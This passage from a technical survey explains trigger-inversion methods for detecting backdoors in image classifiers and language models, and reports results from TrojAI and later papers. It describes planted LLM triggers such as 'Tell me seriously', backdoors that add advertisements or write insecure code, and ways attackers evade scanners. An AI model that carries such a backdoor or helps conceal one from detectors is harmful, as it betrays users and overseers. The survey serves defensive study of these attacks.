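$$\ell\big(t,\;h((1-m)\cdot g(x) + m\cdot v)\big), \qquad v = \text{mean}\big(m\cdot g(G(x))\big).$$

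This is Neural Cleanse's stamping formula applied to features. FeatureRE transforms the available clean images, averages the selected activations of the transformed images to get $v$, and pastes these values into the features of clean images. If the network then outputs $t$ more than 80% of the time, FeatureRE reports a backdoor.

Three limits apply during the search:

- The transformed image must stay close to the original, as measured by the average squared difference between their pixels.
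- The selected activations must vary little from image to image. Values of 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1 would pass, but 2, 6 and 10 would not, although both sets average 6.
- The mask may cover at most 5% of the features.

Without a limit on the mask, the optimiser could replace nearly all the features of a truck with those of a deer, and even a clean network would classify the truck as a deer. Neural Cleanse penalises large masks for the same reason. FeatureRE therefore still depends on the trigger being small, but "small" here means using few inner activations and changing the pixels only slightly overall. A filter can meet both conditions even if it changes every pixel.

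These limits involve the same trade-off as the size budget in ABS. In tests on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, raising the feature limit from 3% to 10% increased the backdoors caught from 17 to 19 and the false alarms from none to two. More than doubling the default limit on pixel changes caught one more backdoor and raised false alarms from one to three. These effects are small, but they go in the direction one would expect if clean models also had compact features that can take over the decision. The formula allows a few "antler" activations to pass all three limits.

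The main comparison with ABS gives the following results. In the last row, the attacker's own network generates a different trigger for each image.

| Dataset and trigger | Backdoored models | Caught by ABS | Caught by FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, warp | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| GTSRB, warp | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, filter | 20 | 13 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, warp | 20 | 11 | 18 |
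| CIFAR-10, different for each image | 20 | 3 | 19 |

On CIFAR-10, ABS raised no false alarms and FeatureRE raised one among 20 clean models. The figure is the same for all four kinds of trigger, so the clean models were probably the same 20 each time. One false alarm in 20 is compatible with a true rate from well under 1% to about 25%, which is too wide a range to show how often FeatureRE would raise false alarms on a public repository.

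The same team later tested Neural Cleanse on 20 backdoored models for each kind of trigger. It detected 19 of the models with fixed pixel patterns, 8 of those with warps and only 2 of those with filters.

FeatureRE can also repair a model by reversing the sign of the activations in the mask. On five sets of models with filters, warps and image-specific triggers, this cut the average attack success rate from 96.8% to 0.3% with almost no loss of accuracy. But FeatureRE relies on the assumption that the trigger's features work independently of the others. When Wang and colleagues trained models to violate this assumption, FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The models' accuracy on clean images also fell, from 94.3% to 87.4%.

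### Searching for a space in which the trigger is small

A change that covers the whole image can be tiny in another description of it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* mentions frequency space, which describes an image by the strengths of wave patterns instead of by its pixels. A grey image of 32 × 32 pixels becomes 1,024 wave strengths, one of which represents the average brightness. The 2% brightening from the beginning of this section changes all 1,024 pixels but only that one wave strength.

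Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, use this idea without telling the scanner which description to look for. They write a stamped image as

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\cdot\phi(x) + m\cdot D\big),$$

where $\phi$ translates the image into the other space and $\phi^{-1}$ translates it back. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the formula from Neural Cleanse. UNICORN trains one network to act as $\phi$ and another as its inverse, while it searches for the mask and pattern. The mask may cover up to 10% of the new space.

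This keeps the size assumption but makes it much weaker. Anyone can check whether a trigger fits into 10% of the pixels, but here the 10% applies to a space that the optimiser designs, and a flexible enough network might squeeze almost any transformation into it. UNICORN therefore needs further restrictions. Translating an image into that space and back must return nearly the same image, and the stamped image must have a structural similarity score above 0.85. As in FeatureRE, a small part of the inner features (again up to 10%) must produce the target label whatever the rest contain.

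In a test on one type of network, removing the restriction on inner features lowered the reconstructed triggers' success rate on new images from 94% to about 65%. Wang and colleagues explain that a search without this restriction finds general transformations that have little to do with the backdoor.

UNICORN detected 19 of 20 models backdoored with pixel patterns, 20 of 20 with filters and 18 of 20 with warps, and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models. Its reconstructed triggers worked on an average of 95.6% of images across all the networks and eight attacks tested. The TrojAI report repeats this figure and calls UNICORN a robust solution. But a high success rate doesn't establish that UNICORN found the planted backdoor, since natural triggers can also have high success rates.

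### Starting from the benign features

Xu and colleagues use the defender's clean images to identify the features the network needs for its ordinary work, and look for the backdoor in what remains. Their method, BTI-DBF, learns a feature mask $m$ by minimising

$$\ell\big(y,\;h(m\cdot g(x))\big) - \ell\big(y,\;h((1-m)\cdot g(x))\big)$$

over clean images $x$ with correct labels $y$. The selected features alone should give the right label, and the others alone should give a wrong one. BTI-DBF then trains a network to alter images so that the selected features stay the same and the remaining ones change as much as possible. The label that the classifier most often gives to the altered images is the suspected target. This takes one search for the whole model instead of one per label, and about a minute on CIFAR-10, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time.

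BTI-DBF sets no limit on how many features the backdoor may use, and the optimiser determines how they are divided. It does require the total change to the image's pixels to stay below a threshold. This limit suits faint patterns, filters and warps, but a large opaque patch could exceed it.

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 networks. For each attack, they trained ten models with different target labels and ran every method five times on each. The table shows how often each method identified the target label, which random guessing would do 10% of the time.

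| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended picture | 100% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Patch, poisoned images keep correct labels | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Warp | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| Different for each image | 18% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| Reduced number of colours | 16% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

Neural Cleanse did perfectly on the triggers that look the same on every image, even the one that covers the whole image. It did little better than guessing on the other three. So how much a trigger varies between images seems to matter more here than how many pixels it changes.

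These results for FeatureRE are much worse than those in its own paper, where it caught 18 of 20 warp backdoors and 19 of 20 with image-specific triggers. The scoring may be part of the reason. Xu and colleagues fed the transformed images to the classifier and counted the labels, but FeatureRE's objective only requires the target label after those images' activations are pasted into another image's features. When they used FeatureRE for repair, it cut the warp's success rate from 99.6% to 0.02%, which is hard to explain if it had failed to locate the backdoor.

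UNICORN's 34% on the colour-reduction attack also looks odd because its own paper reports that the reconstructed trigger worked on 99% of images for the same type of network. Both results could be correct if triggers reconstructed for unattacked labels worked about as well, because the success rate would then not show which label was attacked.

Without the step that separates out benign features, BTI-DBF found the warp's target label in 24% of trials instead of 100%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on backdoor and benign features being at least partly separate. They tried two attacks meant to blur that separation, and their repair still reduced the attack success rate to below 2%.

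All the models in the comparison had backdoors, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. On a clean model, BTI-DBF would still divide the features and alter the images, and one label would still come up most often. Xu and colleagues designed it to repair models and clean incoming images, and a defender would need another test to tell whether someone had tampered with a model. She could still run the repair as a precaution. In 16 combinations of dataset and attack, it brought the attack success rate below 10% and lowered accuracy by less than five points.

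## How well has trigger inversion worked on large collections of models, including language models?

In most published tests, the researchers who designed a scanner also trained many of the models it scanned. In TrojAI, the IARPA research programme, research teams built the detectors, while a separate evaluation team trained clean and backdoored models and kept some of them hidden. Each round of the programme used a new collection of models and often a new kind of task.

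### How TrojAI tested the detectors

In a typical round, the evaluators published a training set of models, hid a test set, and kept a holdout set in reserve. Each team packaged its detector as sealed software, which NIST, the US standards agency, ran on the test models with no internet connection. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they could adjust a detector to the hidden test models by trial and error. The evaluators used the holdout set to check for this.

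The training sets helped the teams considerably. One round on text included 1,656 example models. TopoTrigger, for instance, passes the properties of its reconstructed triggers to a second classifier trained on known clean and backdoored models. Reese and colleagues report that TopoTrigger's accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in training models. A defender with one downloaded model has no such collection. In later rounds the evaluators published far fewer examples, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored model.

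The first rounds used image classifiers with coloured polygons or photo filters as triggers. A model could contain up to four triggers, and some worked only on images of one label, in one part of the image or in one colour. The evaluators often put the polygon on images of other labels too and kept those labels correct, so that the network couldn't learn to respond to the polygon alone. Later rounds covered object detectors, text models, game-playing agents, malware detectors and large language models (LLMs) with up to 9 billion weights. In an object detector, a trigger could also make an object disappear from the output or move the box around it.

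### Results from 17 rounds

Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds, and list results from three teams in 17 rounds. They give both AUC and cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. Lower cross-entropy is better, and a detector that gives every model a 50% chance of being backdoored scores 0.69.

| Round | Best AUC | Cross-entropy of the best entry | AUC of other teams |
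|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | 0.30 | |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.88, 0.71 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.91, 0.65 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.90, 0.61 |
| Text sentiment, March 2021 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Text sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Names in text, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
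| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Text "summary" round, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.85, 0.75 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.17 | |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.48 | |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.28 | |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 0.11 | |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 1.00 | 0.06 | |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.29 | |
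| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.65 | |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

The best AUC was at least 0.91 in 15 of the 17 rounds. This is good evidence that a well-tuned scanner can usually rank backdoored models above clean ones, at least when the models resemble its training examples. But performance varied widely between scanners. In February 2021, one team reached an AUC of 0.93 and another only 0.61 on the same models. In August 2020, the detector with an AUC of 0.71 ranked models somewhat better than chance, but its cross-entropy of 6.19 shows that it assigned extremely high probabilities to many wrong answers.

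The three rounds with a perfect AUC are little evidence of how well inversion works, because the methods used in them don't reconstruct a trigger by optimisation. For the game-playing agents, the detector measured how strongly small changes in the input affected the agent's choices and passed these measurements to a classifier trained on known clean and backdoored agents.

In the LLM round, one team scored how strongly the start of a text predicted its ending, since a backdoored model may have memorised a rare trigger together with its response. The other team used BAIT, which looks for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. BAIT adds each possible first token (a word or part of a word) after many ordinary prompts, and reports a backdoor if one token leads to the same highly probable continuation across prompts. For example, if the backdoor makes a model answer "Michael! He is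 the best!", the model tends to continue with the rest of that text when BAIT adds "Michael" after ordinary prompts.

That LLM round was also fairly easy and had only 12 test models. The attacker's phrases and responses were fixed, and the models had learned them so thoroughly that one completed "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. The evaluators then built subtler backdoors, including one that makes a model answer the question correctly and then advertise a related fictional product. These advertisements vary with the question, so BAIT has no fixed sentence to find.

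The programme gives no inversion result for eight of the detection rounds in its list of datasets. Four are on cybersecurity, two on game-playing agents, one on question answering (August 2023) and one on LLMs that follow instructions (October 2024). Inversion didn't necessarily fail in all of them, because teams could also use weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running it. Weight analysis is much faster and worked best on small models, including many of the cybersecurity models. The missing LLM result is more worrying, because that round had 136 test models and came after the evaluators had recognised that fixed phrases were too easy. In their summary, Reese and colleagues call LLMs an unsolved challenge and describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for them.

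### The limits that TrojAI found

According to Reese and colleagues, inversion assumes that a trigger is consistent and "small (in the feature space)". FeatureRE makes the same assumption, which is looser than the original one about pixels. They also say that inversion can work poorly if several triggers lead to the same label or if a trigger looks like an ordinary pattern in the data.

"Dual-key" backdoors in models that answer questions about pictures activate only if one trigger is in the picture and another is in the question. Scanners that searched for only one of the triggers found nothing useful. TIJO searches for both at once, and raised the AUC on such models from 0.6 to 0.92. GRASP, an attack designed by one of the TrojAI teams, interferes with the optimiser instead. It changes how the model's output varies around stamped inputs, which defeats gradient-based inversion without weakening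 the backdoor.

Scanning time became a serious problem with object detectors. A scanner must consider many pairs of labels and many possible boxes. Existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours per model, but the time limit in one round was 10 minutes. ODSCAN, a scanner built for this task, picks out a few promising pairs of labels, then concentrates on the boxes that respond most to the trigger. It finished in a few hundred seconds per model.

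Object detectors also have natural triggers. Patches can succeed more than 50% of the time on clean detectors, while ODSCAN's reconstructions of planted triggers often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time. Success rate alone can't distinguish natural triggers from planted ones, so ODSCAN also uses the detector's confidence in each box. It classified 94% of 594 models correctly, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

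### What is a small trigger in text?

For text, the natural measure of trigger size is the number of tokens, so the counterpart of a size budget in ABS is a limit on the number of tokens in the reconstructed trigger. Even a limit of three tokens allows 27 trillion sequences with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

An image optimiser can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether the loss falls, but words can't be changed in such small steps. PICCOLO and DBS, two scanners that TrojAI teams used for text, therefore search over mixtures of words. A mixture gives every word in the vocabulary a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The optimiser can adjust the weights gradually, but an attacker couldn't type a mixture such as 73% "tell" and 27% "say".

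DBS deals with this by gradually lowering a setting called the temperature, which controls how evenly the weights are spread. If two words have scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 73% and 27%, but a temperature of 0.1 gives the first word more than 99.99%. Starting with a low temperature would leave the optimiser stuck on whichever word it tried first. PICCOLO finds likely trigger words and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to them, so it doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. Its AUC was around 0.9 on 3,839 models, mostly from three TrojAI rounds.

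Natural triggers exist in text too. Adding "magnificent" to a bad film review may well make a clean sentiment classifier answer "positive". This resembles the antlers that make an image classifier answer "deer", but it is arguably less of a mistake, since the word does express approval. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, argue that an attacker would avoid such words because they are easy to notice in a negative review. A scanner could exclude them with a blacklist, but nobody has a complete blacklist for every task.

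### Searching one word at a time

Li and colleagues trained five copies of FLAN-T5-small, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and planted a backdoor in each with the trigger phrase "Tell me seriously". The phrase made the models answer "positive" to at least 98% of negative reviews. They trained another five models without a backdoor.

Their search for a trigger starts with single tokens. For target label $t$ and candidate $z$, it measures

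$$M_t(z) = \text{average of } \big(p(s) - p(t)\big)$$

over clean reviews that don't belong to $t$. Here $p(s)$ is the probability the model gives to the review's own label after the candidate is added, and $p(t)$ is the probability of the target. If the model is 90% sure that a review is negative, the difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a candidate brings the probability of "negative" down to 20%, the difference becomes 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Lower values therefore mean a more effective trigger.

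On its own, this score would favour words like "magnificent", so the search adds a penalty:

$$L_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda K_t(z).$$

$K_t(z)$ is the average cosine similarity between the model's inner activations for the candidate and for clean reviews with the target label. "Magnificent" should activate much the same features as a positive review and receive a large penalty, and "seriously" a smaller one. The main experiments use a $\lambda$ of 40, so a difference of 0.05 in similarity counts for as much as the whole range of $M_t$, which is from −1 to 1. The penalty therefore strongly affects the ranking, although the planted words stayed in the top 20 over a wide range of $\lambda$.

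The search keeps the 20 best tokens, tries adding every other token to them in every order, keeps the 20 best pairs, and repeats this for three tokens. Before the search, Li and colleagues measured how strongly the original FLAN-T5 model, without their training, associated each token with each label. They used these measurements to blacklist 3,088 tokens for "positive" and 3,028 for "negative", each about a tenth of the vocabulary.

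"Seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored models. In the two models for which the paper gives three-token results, the full phrase ranked first in one and second in the other, behind "Overall some treat". To detect backdoors, the search also compares labels by how often their best candidates succeed and how confident the model is in the result. Plotted together, these two measures separated the five infected labels from the 15 uninfected ones.

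This result is encouraging, but the test was very small. The researchers drew the dividing line after seeing all ten models, so it isn't clear how well it would work on other models. The limit of three tokens was also exactly the length of the planted phrase, which a defender wouldn't know. Li and colleagues point out that inversion with too low a limit may still recover part of the trigger, which could be enough to detect the backdoor, but they didn't test longer triggers.

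### When natural phrases beat the planted one

In the follow-up paper, *CSO-LLM*, Li and colleagues ranked triggers for a FLAN-T5-small model with the same planted phrase, using the margin score $M_t$ alone, without the penalty. "Seriously" came 830th among single tokens, and "Tell me seriously" came 1,892nd among three-token phrases. The top single tokens included "Effective" and "adept", and the top phrase was "rolls deeply eficient" (the tokeniser splits "deficiency", leaving a piece that begins with this odd spelling).

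A clean model had equally effective phrases. The following table converts the margin scores into the average probability of "positive" on negative reviews, assuming the two labels' probabilities add up to 1.

| Model | Trigger | Average probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Best single token, "loves" | 35% |
| Clean | Best three tokens found | 99.8% |
| Backdoored | "Tell me seriously" | 99.4% |

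In the clean model, natural triggers were fairly weak when limited to one token but almost perfect when allowed up to three. The best was as short as the planted phrase and slightly more effective, so neither length nor effectiveness can identify the planted trigger.

Li and colleagues therefore adapt class subspace orthogonalisation (CSO), which penalises the target label's own features during the search. For each negative review, they compare the change in the model's inner activations caused by adding the candidate phrase with the difference in activations between that review and a positive one. The penalty is the average cosine similarity between the two. The word "effective" moves a review towards ordinary positive reviews and gets a penalty of 0.327, while "seriously" gets 0.100 because it produces the same label through a different change in activations.

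With a weight of 50 on this penalty, "seriously" rose from 830th to second, and "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th. The published values don't reproduce the ranking exactly. For example, "Handy" has a better combined score than "infectious" (11.6 against 12.3) but a worse rank. The general effect is still clear, and it also appears in the larger experiments.

A defender needs to choose the weight and the inner layer without a model known to be clean. Li and colleagues suggest making copies of the suspect model, planting a known trigger in some of them, and choosing the settings that best detect it. This still works if the suspect model already has an unknown backdoor, since the known one is added to it.

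The tests covered four language models, the largest with 4 billion weights, on film reviews and on questions sorted into seven topics. Each setting had ten clean models and ten backdoored ones. The table gives results for the trigger "Tell me seriously" on the largest model, where the attacker had changed the labels of training examples. A detection counts only if the scanner also identifies the right target label. The running times are for a smaller model with 0.6 billion weights.

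| Method | Topics: backdoors found | Topics: clean models flagged | Reviews: backdoors found | Reviews: clean models flagged | Minutes per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO, searching real tokens | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1,400 |
| CSO, searching continuous values | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 20 |
| Same token search without the penalty | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | not given |
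| DBS | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 |
| PICCOLO | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 60 |

The continuous version adjusts the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. It is much faster, but its result usually doesn't correspond to real words, so it can't give the defender a phrase. The token search recovered all 30 planted tokens in the ten topic models, compared with 8 without the penalty and 1 each for DBS and PICCOLO.

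PICCOLO and DBS did far worse here than in TrojAI. They may be unable to find innocuous phrases in these newer models, but the gap may also come from differences in tuning. TrojAI's teams tuned them for each competition using example models, while Li and colleagues had to adapt them to new models and changed several settings, such as reducing PICCOLO's trigger length from seven to three. Comparing CSO with the same search without the penalty is more informative, because only the penalty differs.

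The token search is also slow, taking almost a full day on a small model. According to the formula in *CSO-LLM*, searching up to three tokens takes the equivalent of 101 scans of the whole vocabulary for each label, and searching up to ten would take 1,081. The method has no fixed limit on trigger length and stops when another token improves the score by less than 5%, but in practice the computation required limits the length. The experiments used only two triggers, the three-token phrase and the single token "mb".

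An attacker can also choose a trigger that the penalty suppresses. The token search still detected all ten models backdoored with "magnificent", but both versions of CSO missed every model backdoored with "fabulous magnificent". Li and colleagues note that the second backdoor is easier to notice, because other positive words partly activate it. This may not matter much to the attacker on typical reviews, but the defender could find such words by accident. When Li and colleagues tried 20 of these words, the median success rate was 42%, compared with 13% in the models with "Tell me seriously". A filter that removes unexpected words from incoming text also caught both trigger words, but it lowered accuracy by 4%.

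### Triggers that have no fixed words

A trigger can also be a style or a sentence structure. In *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of an attacker rewriting "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." The trigger is the order of the clauses, so two sentences that contain it may share no distinctive words. Another attack rewrites text in a particular literary style, and a third adds text written by a language model.

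Limiting the number of tokens does not help against these triggers, because there is no phrase to reconstruct. PICCOLO and DBS sometimes find words that work on the clean sentences the defender happens to have, but Zeng and colleagues calculate that fewer than 5% of random choices of sentences would lead to a success rate of 80%.

CLIBE changes the model's weights instead of its input. It takes a few sentences with one label and searches for a limited weight change that makes the model give them another label. It then checks whether the altered model also gives other sentences that label. Zeng and colleagues expect the change to generalise more strongly in a backdoored model, because it can activate the neurons that the attacker's training connected to the target label. ABS relies on a similar idea when it stimulates a neuron without having the trigger.

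To measure this, CLIBE computes the gap between the target label's score and the original label's score for each of the remaining sentences. If the gap is similar for nearly all of them, the altered weights have overridden the sentences' content. CLIBE measures the spread of the gaps with entropy, which is 0 if they all fall into one bin of a histogram and 2 bits if they are spread evenly over four bins. It treats low entropy as evidence of a backdoor.

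CLIBE reached an average AUC of 0.95 and an F1 score above 0.90 across three attacks of this kind and four classification tasks. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of backdoors found, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers also scanned 49 popular models on Hugging Face, a public model repository, and reported one as very likely to contain a backdoor. They sent Hugging Face evidence of the model's behaviour, but unusual behaviour doesn't prove that somebody tampered with it.

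CLIBE doesn't tell the defender what the trigger is, and Li and colleagues point out that it needs a set of clean models to choose its threshold. When they ran it on the largest model with "Tell me seriously", it found one of ten backdoors in the topic models and three of ten in the review models, and flagged 18 of the 20 clean models. They had reduced the permitted change to the weights because the original setting didn't work on the newer models, and CLIBE was designed mainly for triggers without fixed words. Still, CLIBE's threshold evidently doesn't carry over well to other models.

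### Models that write freely

Most of these methods treat a language model as a classifier with a short list of possible answers, which a model that writes freely doesn't have. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies CSO to models that summarise documents, where the backdoor makes the answers longer. On models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, CSO recovered 24 to 30 of the 30 planted tokens of "Tell me seriously". For the trigger "Briefly", it recovered 14 to 19 of 20, while the comparison method recovered none. The planted triggers were again only one to three tokens long.

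Another approach is to look for the trigger in the model's own output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, that generates text from the suspect model to try to extract poisoned examples it has memorised. The scanner then looks for recurring pieces of text and tests them as triggers. The defender needn't know the target behaviour in advance. On a task where the backdoor produces insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

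This depends on the trigger appearing in the generated text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a backdoor that responds to people obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the trigger, and that text wouldn't have activated the backdoor. A trigger that is a topic or an attitude can be worded in many ways, so there may be no repeated phrase to extract.

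Even a trigger with fixed words may have many substitutes. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted ones also drew harmful answers from backdoored LLMs. This gives a scanner more chances to find a phrase that works, but that phrase may not be the attacker's. To repair a text classifier, *BadLLM-TG* (2026) trains a language model to write substitute triggers, then retrains the classifier to ignore them. But it identifies the target label from how poisoned data behaves during training, which a defender with only the finished model can't observe.

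The features that CSO relies on may also be less separate in language models than it assumes. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 24 billion weights in which a planted trigger switches the output to another language. They identified the ten attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that mattered most for the trigger, and the ten that mattered most for the output language in normal use. The two lists shared three to six heads. If a planted trigger works through the same components as the behaviour it imitates, a penalty on those components could keep the search from finding the planted trigger as well as the natural ones.
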